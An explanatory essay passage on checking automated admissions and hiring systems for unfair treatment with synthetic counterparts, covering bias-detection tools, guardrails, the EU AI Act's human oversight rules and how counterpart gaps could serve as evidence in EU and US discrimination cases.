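### Applicants who see their counterparts

Alexa would find it much easier to challenge her rejection if she could see her counterpart. But Biewer and colleagues suggest that organisations may need to restrict access, because applicants could use counterparts to game the system. An applicant who learns that one more point on a test would raise her score sharply can retake the test, while an equally good applicant without that information might not think to.

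The risk depends on which feature differs. Alexa can't change which university she attended, and the admissions office can check her certificate if she lies about it. A self-reported skill is much easier to exaggerate. Some changes are real improvements, which an organisation should welcome.

Publishing counterparts to everyone carries a larger risk. Each report reveals the system's score for an invented person, and the search looks for places where scores change steeply. A coaching company that collected a few hundred reports could work out where many of the cutoffs are and sell that information.

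However, secrecy also protects a university from complaints. One compromise is to show the counterpart only to applicants whom the system treated worse than their counterpart, and only after the final decision, while giving a regulator access to every counterpart. The university should then fix the fault before the next round, which would also make the disclosed information less useful for gaming the system.

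### Patterns across many flags

A single flag rarely shows whether a fault is isolated or part of a pattern. Biewer and colleagues propose logging the results and checking whether the system treats some groups unfairly more often than others. Suppose a group makes up 30 per cent of applicants. If chance alone determined who was flagged, about 34 of the 113 flags would concern its members, and 50 or more would do so only about once in a thousand times. With three flags, as in the story, all three would still concern its members by chance about once in 37 times.

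The analyst should count better and worse treatment separately, since ten flags of each kind would otherwise look like 20 cases of the same problem. Counting only confirmed flags would also help, because people with unusual backgrounds may be wrongly flagged more often. Neither the decision system nor Unica needs data on race or sex for this analysis, but somebody has to hold it. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, but the draft AI Act included an exception for detecting bias in high-risk systems.

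Akash and colleagues' tool, Remi, learns rules that describe where unfair treatment occurs. It labels each pair of a person and a counterpart as fair or unfair, then trains a decision tree to predict the label. For their simulated hiring program, which favours experience and a good college rank, Remi produced 97 rules that covered 98 per cent of the 2,250 applicants whose decision changed with their ethnicity. One rule covered 301 of these applicants. It picks out those with a college rank between 14.6 and 17.25 and about 12 to 15 years of experience, whose counterparts attend lower-ranked colleges.

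The program's code explains why Remi needed so many rules. Outside the top five colleges, a person and a counterpart whose college ranks five places lower get different decisions exactly when the person's years of experience minus their college rank is above −5 and at most 0. The tree splits on one feature at a time, so it has to cover this diagonal band with many small boxes. A reader who saw only the 97 rules might miss the simple fault behind them.

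Remi can use its rules as guardrails, which block or change the program's decision when an applicant falls into an unfair region. In the hiring example, the guardrails reduced unfair cases from 2,250 to two. Replacing the program with an ordinary decision tree trained on the counterparts' outcomes raised the number to 2,430. For neural networks, guardrails cut discriminatory decisions by 40 to 70 per cent.

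A guardrail can also pass the applicant to a human reviewer. This stops the program from treating that person unfairly, but the Joint Research Centre's results don't show that the reviewer will be fairer.

The university's monitor could supply far more data for such rules than its three flags provide. A search with 3,000 steps for each applicant produces about 12 million comparisons, including those that passed. If the comparisons reveal a serious pattern, Biewer and colleagues recommend that Unica make sure nobody uses the system until someone has explained the pattern. If the fault affects only one kind of applicant, the university might instead exclude those applicants from automatic scoring.

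### What the European AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used in university admissions, hiring and credit scoring. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) explains that oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those rights include freedom from discrimination. Overseers must be able to understand and respond to anomalies in a system's output.

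The Act divides the work between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and keep monitoring it after it goes on the market. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system in use. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities.

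None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as admissions, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

While the Act was still a draft, Biewer and colleagues argued that organisations are legally obliged to use technical measures such as their monitor if this is the only way to ensure effective human oversight. The final Act keeps the general duties behind this argument, but the "only way" condition is hard to meet.

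An organisation can usually cite other methods, such as comparing applicants with earlier real cases, proving mathematically that a small network is fair, or replacing the system with a formula simple enough for Unica to check by hand. The Act doesn't mention synthetic counterparts or require individual fairness as computer scientists define it. Corrêa and colleagues found only five mentions of fairness in its 144 pages and no definition of it in the binding text.

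Nobody has shown that the monitor makes oversight effective, either. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. A monitor can supply some of the facts. It can't give Unica the authority to overrule the system, or make her want to when her employer would prefer she didn't. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) makes a similar point about the law's reliance on people, writing that simply including a human is unlikely to prevent a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes.

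Regulators may also struggle to check whether an organisation complies with oversight requirements. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take far more resources. For example, a university could satisfy a checklist by installing a monitor whose tolerance function is so permissive that the monitor never flags anyone.

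The Act therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Biewer and colleagues make. A monitor is one possible way to meet the oversight duty, and a provider who offers no such tool should have to explain how else an overseer could notice unfair scores among thousands of applications.

### A gap between counterparts as evidence in court

A rejected applicant who sues for discrimination normally has to prove it, which is difficult when the employer or university controls the system. Biewer and colleagues point out that the European Court of Justice shifts the burden of proof if a claimant shows an apparent case of discrimination and would otherwise have no effective way to enforce the law. The defendant must then justify the difference or show that it has another cause. Biewer and colleagues consider the monitor's results suitable evidence for shifting the burden.

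The EU's 2000 directive on racial equality defines direct discrimination by comparing a person's treatment with how another "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. This helps the case for testing with synthetic counterparts, because the words "would be" allow a comparison with a hypothetical person, and a synthetic counterpart gives a definite answer about how that person would have been treated.

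But a gap is relevant only if it is connected to a protected attribute. If a bank's system gives a large bonus for a seventh year of work, a person with six years may have a fair complaint that the system is arbitrary, but no discrimination claim. EU law generally lets private organisations make arbitrary choices outside certain areas and protected grounds. Biewer and colleagues argue that this freedom exists to protect human choices and should not extend to a program that has merely learned to discriminate. They would require an objective justification for any unequal treatment by such a system. A bank could reply that it freely chose the system, although probably nobody there chose the bonus for the seventh year.

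Alexa has a better case, because her university's students are mostly people of colour. She could claim indirect discrimination, which means that an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. One counterpart would hardly be enough to prove this. In the 1995 *Royal Copenhagen* case on equal pay for women and men, the court wanted comparisons between groups large enough to rule out chance. Alexa's lawyer would need to show that the system also marks down other universities with similar students, and the monitor's logs could provide that evidence.

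American law also distinguishes between these types of claim. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described its usual test of causation in employment discrimination as changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes. Flipping the recorded sex in an application does this. If an employer's system rejects Margaret and accepts an otherwise identical man every time, that is strong evidence that her sex caused the rejection. A flip can't provide such evidence when the system doesn't receive the attribute.

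Federal law also prohibits employers from using neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group without a business need, but claimants usually have to prove this with group statistics. Alexa would have more difficulty suing an American university because, since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals can sue under the main federal law on race discrimination in education only for intentional discrimination. A gap caused by her university's rank would not prove intent, though it might if the university being sued knew about the pattern and kept the system because of it.

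The nearest American equivalent to individual fairness is the "class of one" claim, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). A person can sue a public body for intentionally treating her differently from similar people without any rational basis, and she need not belong to a protected group. The court has since barred public employees from bringing such claims against their employers, partly because employment decisions involve individual judgment. A fixed scoring formula involves much less judgment, but a claimant would still have to persuade a court to accept an invented person as the comparison.
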